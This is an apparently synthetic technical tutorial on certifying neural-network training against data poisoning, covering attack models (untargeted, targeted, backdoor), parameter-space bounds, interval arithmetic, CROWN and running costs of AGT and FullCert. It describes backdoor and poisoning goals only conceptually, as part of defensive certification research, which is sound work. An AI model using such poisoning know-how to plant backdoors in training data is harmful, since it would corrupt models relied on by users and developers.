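# Bounding the parameters reachable by gradient descent on poisoned data

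## Poisoned data and the set of models training could produce

Data poisoning means altering, adding or removing training examples to change the resulting model. The attack is practical because large models learn from more data than anybody can check, and poisoning a small fraction of it can be enough. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 1% of the training data made a model misclassify chosen inputs. Most defences look for signs of known attacks, so new ones can get past them. Researchers have therefore looked for mathematical guarantees that hold against every attack up to a stated size, including attacks not yet invented. Since 2024 they have been able to get such guarantees for ordinary neural-network training by computing a region that must contain every model the training run could have produced under any such attack,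 then bounding how badly the worst model in that region behaves.

### Training as a function of the data

A model here is a function $f(x,\theta)$ that turns an input $x$ (an image, say, or a row of measurements) into an output by way of a long list of numbers $\theta$, the parameters. Training begins from some initial list $\theta^{(0)}$ and adjusts it to lower a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far the output lies from the correct label $y$. Gradient descent does this by repeating one step:

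$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{B}^{(t)}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{B}^{(t)}} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(f(x,\theta^{(t-1)}),y\big)$$

The sum runs over $\mathcal{B}^{(t)}$, the batch of examples that step $t$ uses. Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ is the rate at which the loss rises as one parameter increases, so subtracting the gradient moves the parameters in a direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far they move. The parameters after $T$ steps are the trained model.

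If the initial parameters, the order of the examples and the training settings are fixed, training is a function $M$ that maps a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ to parameters $\theta = M(\mathcal{D})$. A poisoned example changes the gradient at every step whose batch contains it, and the shifted parameters then change the gradients of all the clean examples that come afterwards. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, give this chain of effects across steps as one reason why guarantees about training are harder to obtain than guarantees about a single prediction. Another is that the attacker has more freedom, since training depends on a whole dataset, any part of which may be poisoned, rather than on one input.

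### What an attacker may want, and may do

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) sorts poisoning attacks by their goal. An untargeted attack degrades the model in general, and in the extreme case stops training from converging. A targeted attack forces wrong outputs on particular inputs but leaves the model's other behaviour normal, so it is harder to notice. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. One known example is a lane-detection system that misreads road markings when a traffic cone is in view. A backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the input.

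For the mathematics, each goal becomes a score $J(\theta)$ that the attacker wants to be as high as possible. In the untargeted case $J$ is the average loss over some set of examples. In the targeted case it is the share of $k$ test inputs on which the prediction falls outside a safe set $S$:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x^{(i)},\theta)\notin S(x^{(i)},y^{(i)})\big]$$

The safe set may contain labels other than the correct one. For a self-driving car, mistaking a lane marking for a person is safe, but the reverse mistake is not. For a backdoor attack, $J$ counts an input as a failure if the model makes an unsafe prediction on at least one version of it that the trigger could produce.

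What the attacker is able to do is a separate question. A perturbation model $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})$ is the set of all datasets that the attacker could have produced from the original $\mathcal{D}$, and the budget $n$ is the largest number of examples the attacker may touch. Sosnin and colleagues work with these:

- Bounded changes, written $\mathcal{T}^{n,p,\epsilon,q,\nu}_{\text{bounded}}(\mathcal{D})$. The attacker picks up to $n$ examples and changes each within limits, $\|x^{(i)}-\tilde{x}^{(i)}\|_p\le\epsilon$ for the input and $\|y^{(i)}-\tilde{y}^{(i)}\|_q\le\nu$ for the label. The letters $p$ and $q$ say how to measure distance; with $p=\infty$, no single feature may move by more than $\epsilon$. Setting $\nu=0$ leaves the labels clean, and setting $\epsilon=0$ gives an attack on labels alone.
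- Removal, $\mathcal{T}^{n}_{\text{removal}}(\mathcal{D})$. The attacker deletes a set $\mathcal{S}$ of up to $n$ examples, so $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}=\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{S}$.
- Replacement, $\mathcal{T}^{n}_{\text{subs.}}(\mathcal{D})$. The attacker deletes up to $n$ examples and puts the same number of new ones in their place, $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}=(\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{S})\cup\tilde{\mathcal{S}}$ with $|\mathcal{S}|=|\tilde{\mathcal{S}}|\le n$. The new examples can be anything.

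Sosnin and colleagues describe replacement as a generalisation of both bounded changes and removal. This is clearly right for bounded changes but a bit loose for removal. Replacement, as they define it, keeps the dataset the same size, while removal shrinks it, so the average in the update divides by a different number. The definitions alone therefore don't imply that a guarantee against replacement covers removal.

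### The reachable set

Feeding every allowed dataset through training gives the reachable set,

$$\mathcal{R}=\{M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}) : \tilde{\mathcal{D}}\in\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})\}.$$

A toy model with a single parameter $\theta$ illustrates the reachable set. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its loss on each number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, so the gradient is $\theta-x$. Starting from $\theta=0$, one step on all four numbers with $\alpha=1$ gives their mean, 2.5. An attacker who may remove one number can change this result to 3, 8/3, 7/3 or 2, so the reachable set has five points, including the clean one. An attacker who may replace one number with any other can put the mean anywhere, so the reachable set is the whole number line. A useful guarantee then requires a limit on how far a single example can move the parameter. Sosnin and colleagues impose this limit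 by clipping, which caps every entry of each example's gradient.

Listing the possibilities works for a toy, and for problems slightly larger than a toy. On a dataset of 128 points in the plane, with one label open to flipping, Sosnin and colleagues simply tried every flip. The approach breaks down very quickly after that. The number of ways to choose 10 examples out of 10,000 is

$$\binom{10{,}000}{10}\approx 2.7\times10^{33},$$

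and a machine that finished a billion training runs every second would need nearly $10^{17}$ years to get through them, millions of times the age of the universe. This count covers removal only. Where the attacker may change inputs, each choice of ten examples opens up a continuum of datasets.

There may be no efficient way to find the worst dataset without checking all the others. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove that computing a prediction's exact robustness is NP-complete, even when the attacker can change only labels and the model can draw only a flat boundary between classes. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and the problem will not be easier for neural networks.

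### From datasets to parameters

We can compute a simpler set $\Theta$ that certainly contains the reachable set, instead of finding the reachable set exactly. Sosnin and colleagues call $\Theta$ a valid parameter-space domain; we call it "parameter bounds". In the toy case with one removal, the interval $[2,3]$ works because it contains all five reachable points. It also contains many values that no removal could produce, such as 2.2, and these extra values are the over-approximation.

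**Theorem.** If $M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\in\Theta$ for every $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}\in\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})$, then for any score $J$

$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}\in\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})} J\big(M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\big)\;\le\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta}J(\theta).$$

*Proof.* Take any allowed $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$; since $M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})$ lies in $\Theta$, its score is at most $\max_{\theta\in\Theta}J(\theta)$.
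This holds for every allowed $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$, so it holds for the worst one. ∎

The proof is very short, but every guarantee that comes from parameter bounds depends on this theorem. It replaces a search over datasets with a search over a region of parameters, for which tools already exist. Because $J$ is arbitrary, one set $\Theta$, computed once during training, works for every attack goal and every test input. The theorem's weakness is that the inequality holds however large $\Theta$ is, so if $\Theta$ is the entire parameter space, the bound is true but useless. The difficulty is finding a $\Theta$ that is small enough to be useful and practical to compute.

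A method is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true property. Using $[2,3]$ in the toy case is sound, and correctly proves that $\theta$ always exceeds 1.5. It is incomplete because the interval includes the values between 2.1 and 2.2, so it can't be used to prove that no removal puts $\theta$ there. When a sound but incomplete method fails to certify a prediction, we can't tell from the failure alone whether a real attack exists or $\Theta$ is too big. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, present what they call the first sound and complete method for gradient training. Their largest experiments use small linear models.

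The soundness proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Lorenz and colleagues point out that PyTorch, the library their implementation uses, does not round in a way that preserves strict bounds, so the proof covers the algorithm but not quite the program. They expect the effect to be negligible in practice, and it probably is.

### Three assumptions

Treating training as a function of the data requires everything else to hold still. Sosnin and colleagues state what this means:

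1. Training processes the examples in the same order with and without the attack.
2. It starts from the same initial parameters.
3. It uses the same hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps.

The attacker may know the data order, the starting point and the training settings, and may even follow the parameters during training, but can influence training only through the data. Because the assumptions fix the order and starting point, a certificate applies only to one random seed, the number that determines the initial parameters and the shuffling. Retraining with a new seed therefore requires a new certificate. Sosnin and colleagues say that their framework could relax the assumptions, but that this would require more computation and give looser bounds.

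The assumption about hyperparameters may be the easiest to break. Engineers often choose a learning rate or a stopping point based on how earlier runs turned out. If those runs used the poisoned data, the attacker has had some influence on the settings. The theorem does not account for this influence, because the certificate covers only the final run and takes its settings as given.

### Differential privacy

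Differential privacy is an older way of limiting what a few examples can do to a model. It applies to a randomised algorithm $\mathcal{M}$, for instance training with random noise in the updates. Call two datasets $A$ and $B$ adjacent if they differ in one example. The algorithm is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all adjacent $A$ and $B$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(A)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(B)\in S]+\delta.$$

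A small $\epsilon$ means that the output hardly betrays whether one person's record was in the data, and $\delta$ allows a small probability of failure. (This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the $\epsilon$ that limits changes to an input. The literature uses the letter for both.)

The guarantee weakens for groups. If $A$ and $B$ differ in two examples, some dataset $C$ is adjacent to both, and applying the definition twice gives a factor $e^{2\epsilon}$ and a failure term $(1+e^{\epsilon})\delta$. For $k$ examples the same argument gives

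$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(A)\in S]\;\le\;e^{k\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(B)\in S]+\frac{e^{k\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1}\,\delta.$$

With $\epsilon=1$ and $k=10$, the factor is about 22,000. An outcome with a chance of one in 100,000 on clean data could then have a chance of more than one in five after ten replacements, before counting $\delta$. Differential privacy therefore gives some protection against poisoning, but that protection disappears quickly as the budget grows.

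Neither differential privacy nor parameter bounds imply the other. Differential privacy holds for every dataset and is a statement about probabilities over the algorithm's randomness, while parameter bounds hold with certainty for one dataset and one seed.

### Where the method came from

The first certified defences against poisoning dealt with simple models. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) estimated the worst loss an attacker could cause when the defender removes outliers and then fits a model to the remaining data. Their bound was approximate and assumed that the dataset was large enough for training and test error to agree, and that outliers in the clean data had little effect on the model. They also constructed an attack that often did nearly as much damage as the bound allowed, so the bound was not wildly pessimistic. With a simple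 defence, models trained on two image datasets resisted attack well, but on a dataset of film reviews, 3% poisoned data could raise the test error from 12% to 23%.

Others changed the training procedure so that poisoning could do only limited harm, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains many models on disjoint parts of the data and takes a vote. The tools for analysing unmodified training came from work on test-time attacks, where the attacker alters the input to a finished model. Researchers there had learned to pass intervals through a network, replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, trace how the technique spread from inputs to weights, and in 2022 to gradients. A bound on the gradient that holds for every weight in an interval also bounds the weights after one update, and those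 bounds can serve as the starting interval for the next update.

Two groups took that step for poisoned training data in June 2024. Sosnin and colleagues, mostly at Imperial College London and ETH Zurich, introduced Abstract Gradient Training (AGT). Lorenz and colleagues, at the CISPA research centre in Saarbrücken and at Oxford, introduced FullCert. The AGT paper claims the first provable guarantees against manipulated training data without changing the model or the learning algorithm. The FullCert paper makes a different, compatible claim to the first deterministic guarantee against attacks on training and test data together. FullCert lets the attacker change every training example slightly, while AGT limits the attacker to $n$ examples but can allow the attacker to replace them entirely.

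In a companion paper of the same month, *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) applied AGT to privacy, replacing the attacker with $k$ people who join or leave the dataset. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and *Abstract Gradient Training*, the fuller account of the framework, appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

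FullCert and the larger AGT experiments use intervals throughout. Lorenz and colleagues chose intervals for FullCert because they are fast, which matters when the computation runs through every step of training, and easy to multiply together. This helps because training with uncertain weights and data multiplies one set by another in every layer.

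## Bounding one example's gradient with intervals

Before the method can bound a whole update, it has to bound the gradient of the loss on a single training example. In ordinary training this gradient is one number per parameter. Under attack it becomes a range, because poisoned examples in earlier steps may have moved the weights, and the attacker may also have changed this example's input or label. For every parameter, the method needs a lower and an upper limit on

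$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(f(\tilde x,\theta),\tilde y\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta\in[\theta_L,\theta_U],\;\; \|x-\tilde x\|_p\le\epsilon,\;\; \|y-\tilde y\|_q\le\nu.$$

Finding the exact limits is NP-hard in general, so Sosnin and colleagues look for limits that may be too wide but are never too narrow. For an example the attacker has not changed, $\epsilon=\nu=0$ and only the weights vary.

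A further simplification replaces every region with a box, in which each number varies between its own limits independently of the others. If $p=\infty$, the attacker's region is already a box. If the attacker's limit is on Euclidean distance, the box is much bigger than the region it replaces. For an image of 784 pixels, the corners of the box are $\sqrt{784}=28$ times as far from the original image as the attacker may go. Sosnin and colleagues accept this because the result is still sound.

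### Interval arithmetic

If $a$ lies in $[a_L,a_U]$ and $b$ lies in $[b_L,b_U]$, then

$$a+b\in[a_L+b_L,\;a_U+b_U],\qquad a-b\in[a_L-b_U,\;a_U-b_L],$$

$$ab\in\big[\min\{a_Lb_L,a_Lb_U,a_Ub_L,a_Ub_U\},\;\max\{a_Lb_L,a_Lb_U,a_Ub_L,a_Ub_U\}\big].$$

Subtraction pairs the lower end of one interval with the upper end of the other, so the widths add there too. All three rules are exact when $a$ and $b$ vary independently.

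A neural network mostly multiplies matrices. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of ordinary products, so the rules above would be enough, but they require a minimum and a maximum at every single multiplication, which the fast matrix routines on a GPU do not provide. Lorenz and colleagues use a formula of Siegfried Rump's instead. It describes an interval matrix $A$ by its centre $m_A=(A_L+A_U)/2$ and its radius $r_A=(A_U-A_L)/2$. The product $C$ of two interval matrices $A$ and $B$ then has

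$$m_C=m_A m_B,\qquad r_C=(|m_A|+r_A)\,r_B+r_A\,|m_B|.$$

Any matrix in the first interval has the form $m_A+D$ and any matrix in the second has the form $m_B+E$, where the entries of $D$ and $E$ are at most the corresponding entries of $r_A$ and $r_B$ in absolute value. Their product differs from $m_Am_B$ by $m_AE+Dm_B+DE$, whose entries are at most those of $r_C=|m_A|r_B+r_A|m_B|+r_Ar_B$ in absolute value, so the bound is sound.

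The formula takes three ordinary matrix products, and Sosnin and colleagues state that any of these interval operations takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary one. The resulting intervals can be wider than necessary. Multiplying $[0,2]$ by $[0,2]$ gives $[0,4]$ by the endpoint rule, but Rump's formula gives $[-2,4]$, because it centres the answer on $1\times1=1$ when the middle of the true range is 2.

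### The forward pass

A network with $K$ layers computes its output by repeating

$$\hat z^{(k)}=W^{(k)}z^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)},\qquad z^{(k)}=\sigma\big(\hat z^{(k)}\big),$$

starting from the input $z^{(0)}=x$. Here $W^{(k)}$ holds the weights of layer $k$ and $b^{(k)}$ its biases (numbers that the layer adds after multiplying). The activation function $\sigma$ is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The output $\hat y$ is $\hat z^{(K)}$, before any activation.

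The interval version has the same structure, but uses the interval product and interval sum in each layer. Because the ReLU never decreases, its output interval comes from applying it to the two ends of the input interval. This is interval bound propagation (IBP), which came out of work on test-time attacks. Training makes the problem harder in two ways.

After training, a network's weights are fixed. A linear layer maps an input interval with centre $m$ and radius $r$ to an interval with centre $Wm+b$ and radius $|W|r$, and the whole network is a piecewise linear function of its input, a property that verification tools exploit. During training the weights vary too, so the output contains products of unknowns, with one more unknown factor for each additional layer. Lorenz and colleagues identify this as a difficulty that test-time verification does not have. Sosnin and colleagues found that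 earlier work on such problems mostly dealt with probabilistic networks, whose weights are random by design.

The other difference is that test-time verification can stop at the output, while bounding a training gradient requires continuing to the loss and then back through every layer. The backward pass reuses the weights and activations of the forward pass.

### The backward pass

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For the squared error $\mathcal{L}=(\hat y-y)^2$ this is $2(\hat y-y)$, so interval subtraction gives

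$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\hat y}\in\big[\,2(\hat y_L-y-\nu),\;2(\hat y_U-y+\nu)\,\big].$$

The computation then moves back one layer at a time. Write $s^{(k)}$ for the error signal of layer $k$, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to $\hat z^{(k)}$, so that $s^{(K)}$ is the derivative just given. With $\circ$ for multiplying entry by entry,

$$s^{(k-1)}=\sigma'\big(\hat z^{(k-1)}\big)\circ\Big(\big(W^{(k)}\big)^{\!\top}s^{(k)}\Big),$$

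$$\nabla_{W^{(k)}}\mathcal L=s^{(k)}\big(z^{(k-1)}\big)^{\!\top},\qquad \nabla_{b^{(k)}}\mathcal L=s^{(k)}.$$

The upper line carries the error signal back through the network, and the lower line computes the gradients from it. A weight's gradient is the error signal at the unit the weight feeds, times the activation the weight multiplies. A bias's gradient is the error signal itself. Replacing each product with its interval counterpart gives an interval for every gradient. The output of each interval operation contains every value its inputs could produce, so the final intervals contain every gradient the attacker could cause.

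The slope $\sigma'$ of the ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so it is known when the interval for $\hat z$ lies entirely on one side of zero. If the interval contains zero, the slope could be 0 or 1, and bounding it by $[0,1]$ can make the interval for the error signal much wider. For example, if $\hat z$ lies in $[-0.1,0.1]$ and the incoming signal lies in $[-0.55,-0.45]$, the outgoing signal lies in $[-0.55,0]$, which is 5.5 times as wide.

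### A worked example

Suppose a network has one hidden unit and no biases, $f(x)=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0.5$. The label is $y=1$, the loss is the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. The clean input is $x=1$, and the attacker may move it anywhere in $[0.9,1.1]$. This is the first training step, so the weights are still known exactly. The table compares the intervals with the true ranges, which contain only the values that some $x$ in $[0.9,1.1]$ produces.

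| Quantity | Interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat z=w_1x$ | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.9, 1.1] |
| $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z)$ | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.9, 1.1] |
| $\hat y=w_2z$ | [0.45, 0.55] | [0.45, 0.55] |
| $\partial\mathcal L/\partial\hat y=2(\hat y-1)$ | [−1.1, −0.9] | [−1.1, −0.9] |
| $\partial\mathcal L/\partial w_2=\partial\mathcal L/\partial\hat y\cdot z$ | [−1.21, −0.81] | [−1, −0.99] |
| $\partial\mathcal L/\partial z=w_2\cdot\partial\mathcal L/\partial\hat y$ | [−0.55, −0.45] | [−0.55, −0.45] |
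| $\partial\mathcal L/\partial w_1=\partial\mathcal L/\partial\hat z\cdot x$ | [−0.605, −0.405] | [−0.5, −0.495] |
| new $w_2$ | [0.581, 0.621] | [0.599, 0.6] |
| new $w_1$ | [1.0405, 1.0605] | [1.0495, 1.05] |

The forward pass and the loss derivative are exact. The error appears when the error signal meets the activation. Its endpoint products are $-1.1\times1.1=-1.21$, $-1.1\times0.9=-0.99$, $-0.9\times1.1=-0.99$ and $-0.9\times0.9=-0.81$, so the interval runs from $-1.21$ to $-0.81$. (Rump's formula is slightly worse, with $[-1.21,-0.79]$.) The true gradient as a function of $x$ is

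$$2(0.5x-1)\,x=x^2-2x,$$

which equals $-0.99$ at both ends of the input range and $-1$ in the middle. The interval has width 0.4 and the true range has width 0.01, so the interval is 40 times too wide. The gradient for $w_1$ is also 40 times too wide, and the update carries the excess into the new weights. From the second step on, the weights are intervals too, and the excess feeds into every later gradient.

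### The dependency problem

The cause is that $x$ appears twice in $2(0.5x-1)x$. The lower limit of $-1.21$ requires $x=0.9$ in the first factor, which makes the error large, and $x=1.1$ in the second, which makes the activation large. A single input cannot have both values, but interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each factor, so it cannot rule out the combination. In effect, it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as separate unknowns. This is known as the dependency problem.

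The same gradient can be written as $(x-1)^2-1$, where $x$ appears only once. Since $x-1$ lies in $[-0.1,0.1]$, its square lies in $[0,0.01]$, and the gradient's exact range is $[-1,-0.99]$. Rewriting works for a network with two weights, but not for one with thousands. Every gradient the method bounds contains repeated quantities. In the backward pass, $z^{(k-1)}$ appears directly in the gradient for $W^{(k)}$ and again inside the error signal, which depends on the output and so on every earlier activation. Each weight matrix also appears in both the forward and backward passes.

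The factor of 40 depends on the example. If the attacker may move $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ either way, the interval for $w_2$'s gradient has width $4\epsilon$ while the true range has width $\epsilon^2$. The interval is therefore $4/\epsilon$ times too wide, and this ratio grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The true range is so narrow because the gradient is flat around $x=1$, where raising the input shrinks the error and enlarges the activation at the same rate. With the label $y=2$, the gradient is $x^2-4x$, which is not flat there, and the interval is only twice as wide as the true range.

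The excess can also distort comparisons between attacks. If the attacker leaves $x=1$ alone and moves the label within $[0.9,1.1]$, the gradient for $w_2$ is $2(0.5-y)$. The interval $[-1.2,-0.8]$ is exact because $y$ appears only once. It is as wide as the interval for the attack on the input, although the label attack moves the gradient 40 times as far. Sosnin and colleagues observe that in regression, where the model predicts a quantity, label poisoning widens the bounds less than input poisoning of the same size, especially in deep networks. They explain that an uncertain input affects both the forward and the backward pass, while an uncertain label affects only the backward pass. Judging by the toy example, part of that difference probably comes from the intervals and not from the attacks.

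### Softmax, cross-entropy and the number of classes

Intervals work well for squared error because its derivative increases with $\hat y$ and decreases with $y$, so the derivative attains both ends of its interval. Binary classification can be just as simple when the network has a single output, which the sigmoid function $p=1/(1+e^{-\hat y})$ turns into the probability of one class. The usual loss is then the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Its derivative with respect to $\hat y$ is $p-y$, which also increases with $\hat y$.

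The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-y\hat y)$ with labels $+1$ and $-1$, is another option for binary classification. Its derivative with respect to $\hat y$ is $-y$ when $y\hat y<1$ and 0 when $y\hat y>1$, so the derivative's interval is a single point unless the range of $y\hat y$ contains 1, in which case it covers everything between $-y$ and 0.

With more than two classes the network has one output for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

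$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(\hat y_j-\hat y_i)}.$$

Each $p_i$ rises with its own logit and falls with all the others. The lowest $p_i$ therefore pairs the lowest $\hat y_i$ with the highest values of the other logits, and the highest $p_i$ does the reverse. This gives the limits that Sosnin and colleagues use:

$$p_i\in\left[\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\hat y_j^U-\hat y_i^L)},\;\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\hat y_j^L-\hat y_i^U)}\right].$$

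The formula in the original AGT paper by Sosnin and colleagues sums over every $j$, including $j=i$, which is sound but needlessly loose. For two logits that both lie in $[-1,1]$, its upper bound on a probability is 3.69, compared with 0.88 in the later version.

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p-y$, where $y$ is now a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The interval for each probability is exact, but the box formed by all the intervals is loose because it does not require the probabilities to add up to 1. With ten classes and every logit in $[-1,1]$, each probability lies between 0.015 and 0.451, so the box includes a point where all ten are 0.451 and add up to 4.51.

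The backward pass then adds up the looseness of these bounds. For example, a unit that feeds all ten logits with a weight of 1 receives the sum of the entries of $p-y$ as its error signal. This sum is always zero, because the entries of $p$ and of $y$ each add up to 1, but interval arithmetic only bounds it to $[-0.85,3.51]$. A network with a single output has no such constraint, so this source of looseness does not arise there.

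Flipped labels make this worse. A real flip moves the 1 from one class to another, changing two entries. The interval version lets every entry lie anywhere in $[0,1]$, so it also allows labels that mark every class as correct, or none. In the ten-class example, the error signal that should be zero now lies in $[-9.85,4.51]$. Sosnin and colleagues point out that if the attacker can only flip labels between certain classes, only those classes need the wide interval.

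The experiments agree with these calculations. Sosnin and colleagues report that interval AGT has trouble producing tight guarantees for multi-class problems, and for handwritten digits they reduced each image to 32 features and trained only a linear model. Label flips also loosen the bounds in binary classification, because a flip moves a label from 0 to 1 while an input moves by only a small $\epsilon$. On a two-class toy dataset, with a hidden layer of 128 units, they found that allowing five label flips per batch gave bounds about as wide as allowing slight changes to the inputs of 200 examples.

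Guarantees about how badly a model performs also need bounds on the loss itself. For the squared error, the largest loss occurs at whichever end of the output interval is further from the label, and the smallest loss is zero if the label lies inside the interval. For the cross-entropy, the largest loss comes from the lowest probability of the correct class. Computing that probability and then its logarithm is numerically unstable, so Lorenz and colleagues do both in one step. Their lower limit on $\log p_c$ is

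$$(\hat y_c^L-a)-\log\Big(\sum_{i\neq c}e^{\hat y_i^U-a}+e^{\hat y_c^L-a}\Big),$$

where $a$ is the largest of $\hat y_c^L$ and all the $\hat y_i^U$. Mathematically $a$ cancels out. In the computer it ensures that no exponent is above zero, so nothing overflows. This matters more here than in ordinary training, since the upper ends of wide intervals can be far larger than any logit the model would really produce.

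### CROWN with uncertain weights

IBP's interval bounds tend to weaken exponentially with network depth, as Sosnin and colleagues note. A linear layer computes each unit's radius by multiplying the input radii by the absolute values of the weights and summing. If the inputs all have the same radius, a unit with 64 incoming weights of $\pm0.1$ gets a radius 6.4 times as large. Three such layers multiply the radius by 262 if all the units are active. Independent random changes to the activations would mostly cancel, shrinking to about 0.8 of their size at each layer.

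CROWN, a method published in 2018 for verifying finished networks, recovers some of the lost cancellation. It starts at the output and works backwards, and at each layer it keeps a linear function of that layer's units that is certain to lie above the output, and another that is certain to lie below it. Going through a linear layer is simple substitution and loses nothing. The ReLU is not linear, so CROWN encloses it between two lines. If $\hat z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

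$$\alpha\hat z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z)\;\le\;\frac{u(\hat z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\in[0,1].$$

An upper bound on the output uses the upper line for units with a positive coefficient and the lower line for units with a negative one. The result is a linear function of the input, and its maximum over a box is easy to find.

Sosnin and colleagues extended CROWN to weights that are themselves intervals. For a network with $m$ layers, their upper bound on output $j$ is the largest value of

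$$\Lambda^{(0)}_{j}x+\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Lambda^{(k)}_{j}\big(b^{(k)}+\Delta^{(k)}_j\big),\qquad \Lambda^{(k-1)}=\big(\Lambda^{(k)}W^{(k)}\big)\circ\lambda^{(k-1)},$$

where $\lambda$ holds the slopes of the chosen lines and $\Delta$ their offsets. Since the weights are intervals, so are the coefficients $\Lambda$. If a coefficient's interval is entirely positive or entirely negative, the choice of line is the same as before. If it contains zero, neither line is safe, and the algorithm replaces the unit with its plain lower or upper limit. As the weight intervals widen, more coefficients will contain zero, and CROWN will lose more of its advantage.

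The printed formulas lose the unit's limit in this last case. They set the slope to zero and store the limit in the offset, but then multiply the offset by a coefficient that already includes the slope. If a single hidden unit has the value 1 and its output weight lies in $[-1,1]$, the printed upper bound is 0, while the true maximum is 1. This is probably a notation error. An implementation has to add the unit's contribution as a separate term.

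For fixed weights CROWN has a good reputation for tightness, but with interval weights it is not always tighter than IBP. Sosnin and colleagues trace this to the order of multiplication. IBP works forwards and computes $W^{(2)}(W^{(1)}x)$, and CROWN works backwards and computes $(W^{(2)}W^{(1)})x$. For ordinary matrices the two are equal. For interval matrices they are not, as two small linear networks show, both with a true output of exactly zero:

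- One input $x\in[0.9,1.1]$ goes to two units with weight 1, and the output subtracts one unit from the other. Working forwards gives $[0.9,1.1]-[0.9,1.1]=[-0.2,0.2]$. Working backwards combines the weights first, $1-1=0$, and gives 0.
- Two inputs are both exactly 1. A unit subtracts one from the other, and the output multiplies the result by a weight in $[0.9,1.1]$. Working forwards gives $1-1=0$, and then 0. Working backwards spreads the uncertain weight over both inputs and gives $[-0.2,0.2]$.

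This is the dependency problem again. Whether the computation starts at the network's input or its output, an uncertain quantity at that end can be copied before the copies can cancel.

To see which effect is larger in practice, Sosnin and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to predict household electricity use, bounded the forward pass with either IBP or CROWN, and compared the average width of the parameter intervals at the end of training. CROWN gave tighter intervals for deeper networks, while IBP could be tighter for shallow, wide ones. This is probably because uncertainty in a deep network's early weights makes the activations reaching later layers uncertain, and CROWN's backward method works better in that case. In their other experiments, they computed both intervals and kept the tighter limit for each number, which is sound because a value that lies in both intervals must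 lie in their overlap.

CROWN could in principle handle the forward and backward passes together, but this would require linear bounds on the derivative of the loss. For the softmax, such bounds can be orders of magnitude looser than bounding each probability between 0 and 1. Sosnin and colleagues therefore got their tightest results with IBP or CROWN on the forward pass and IBP on the backward pass. This combination does not account for the dependency between the two passes. In the worked example, CROWN would change nothing, because the forward pass is already exact and all of the excess arises in the backward pass. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, AGT still relies mostly on IBP and CROWN.

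### Running cost

With IBP, bounding an example's gradient takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass, regardless of the network's size. For $m$ layers of $n$ units (here $n$ is not the attacker's budget), both computations are proportional to $mn^2$ per example.

CROWN takes much more computation than IBP. The lines around each ReLU depend on limits for that unit's input, so the algorithm has to run backwards from every layer, not just the output. That requires on the order of $m^2$ matrix products of $n^3$ operations each, or $\mathcal O(m^2n^3)$ per example. Interval weights multiply this by up to four. Ignoring constants, CROWN takes $mn$ times as much computation as IBP, which is 192 times for three layers of 64 units and 10,000 times for ten layers of 1,000.

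Both methods need extra work to run in a standard training library. PyTorch's automatic differentiation operates on ordinary numbers, while these methods use intervals, so Lorenz and colleagues wrote a library, BoundFlow, with separate versions of the layers and their gradients.

Sosnin and colleagues write that AGT typically takes less than twice as long as standard training. Their own measurements, in seconds per training step, are more mixed:

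| Task | Standard training | With bounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 0.12 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Retinal scans | 0.10 | 0.96 | 9.6 |
| Steering angles from road images | 42 | 53 | 1.3 |

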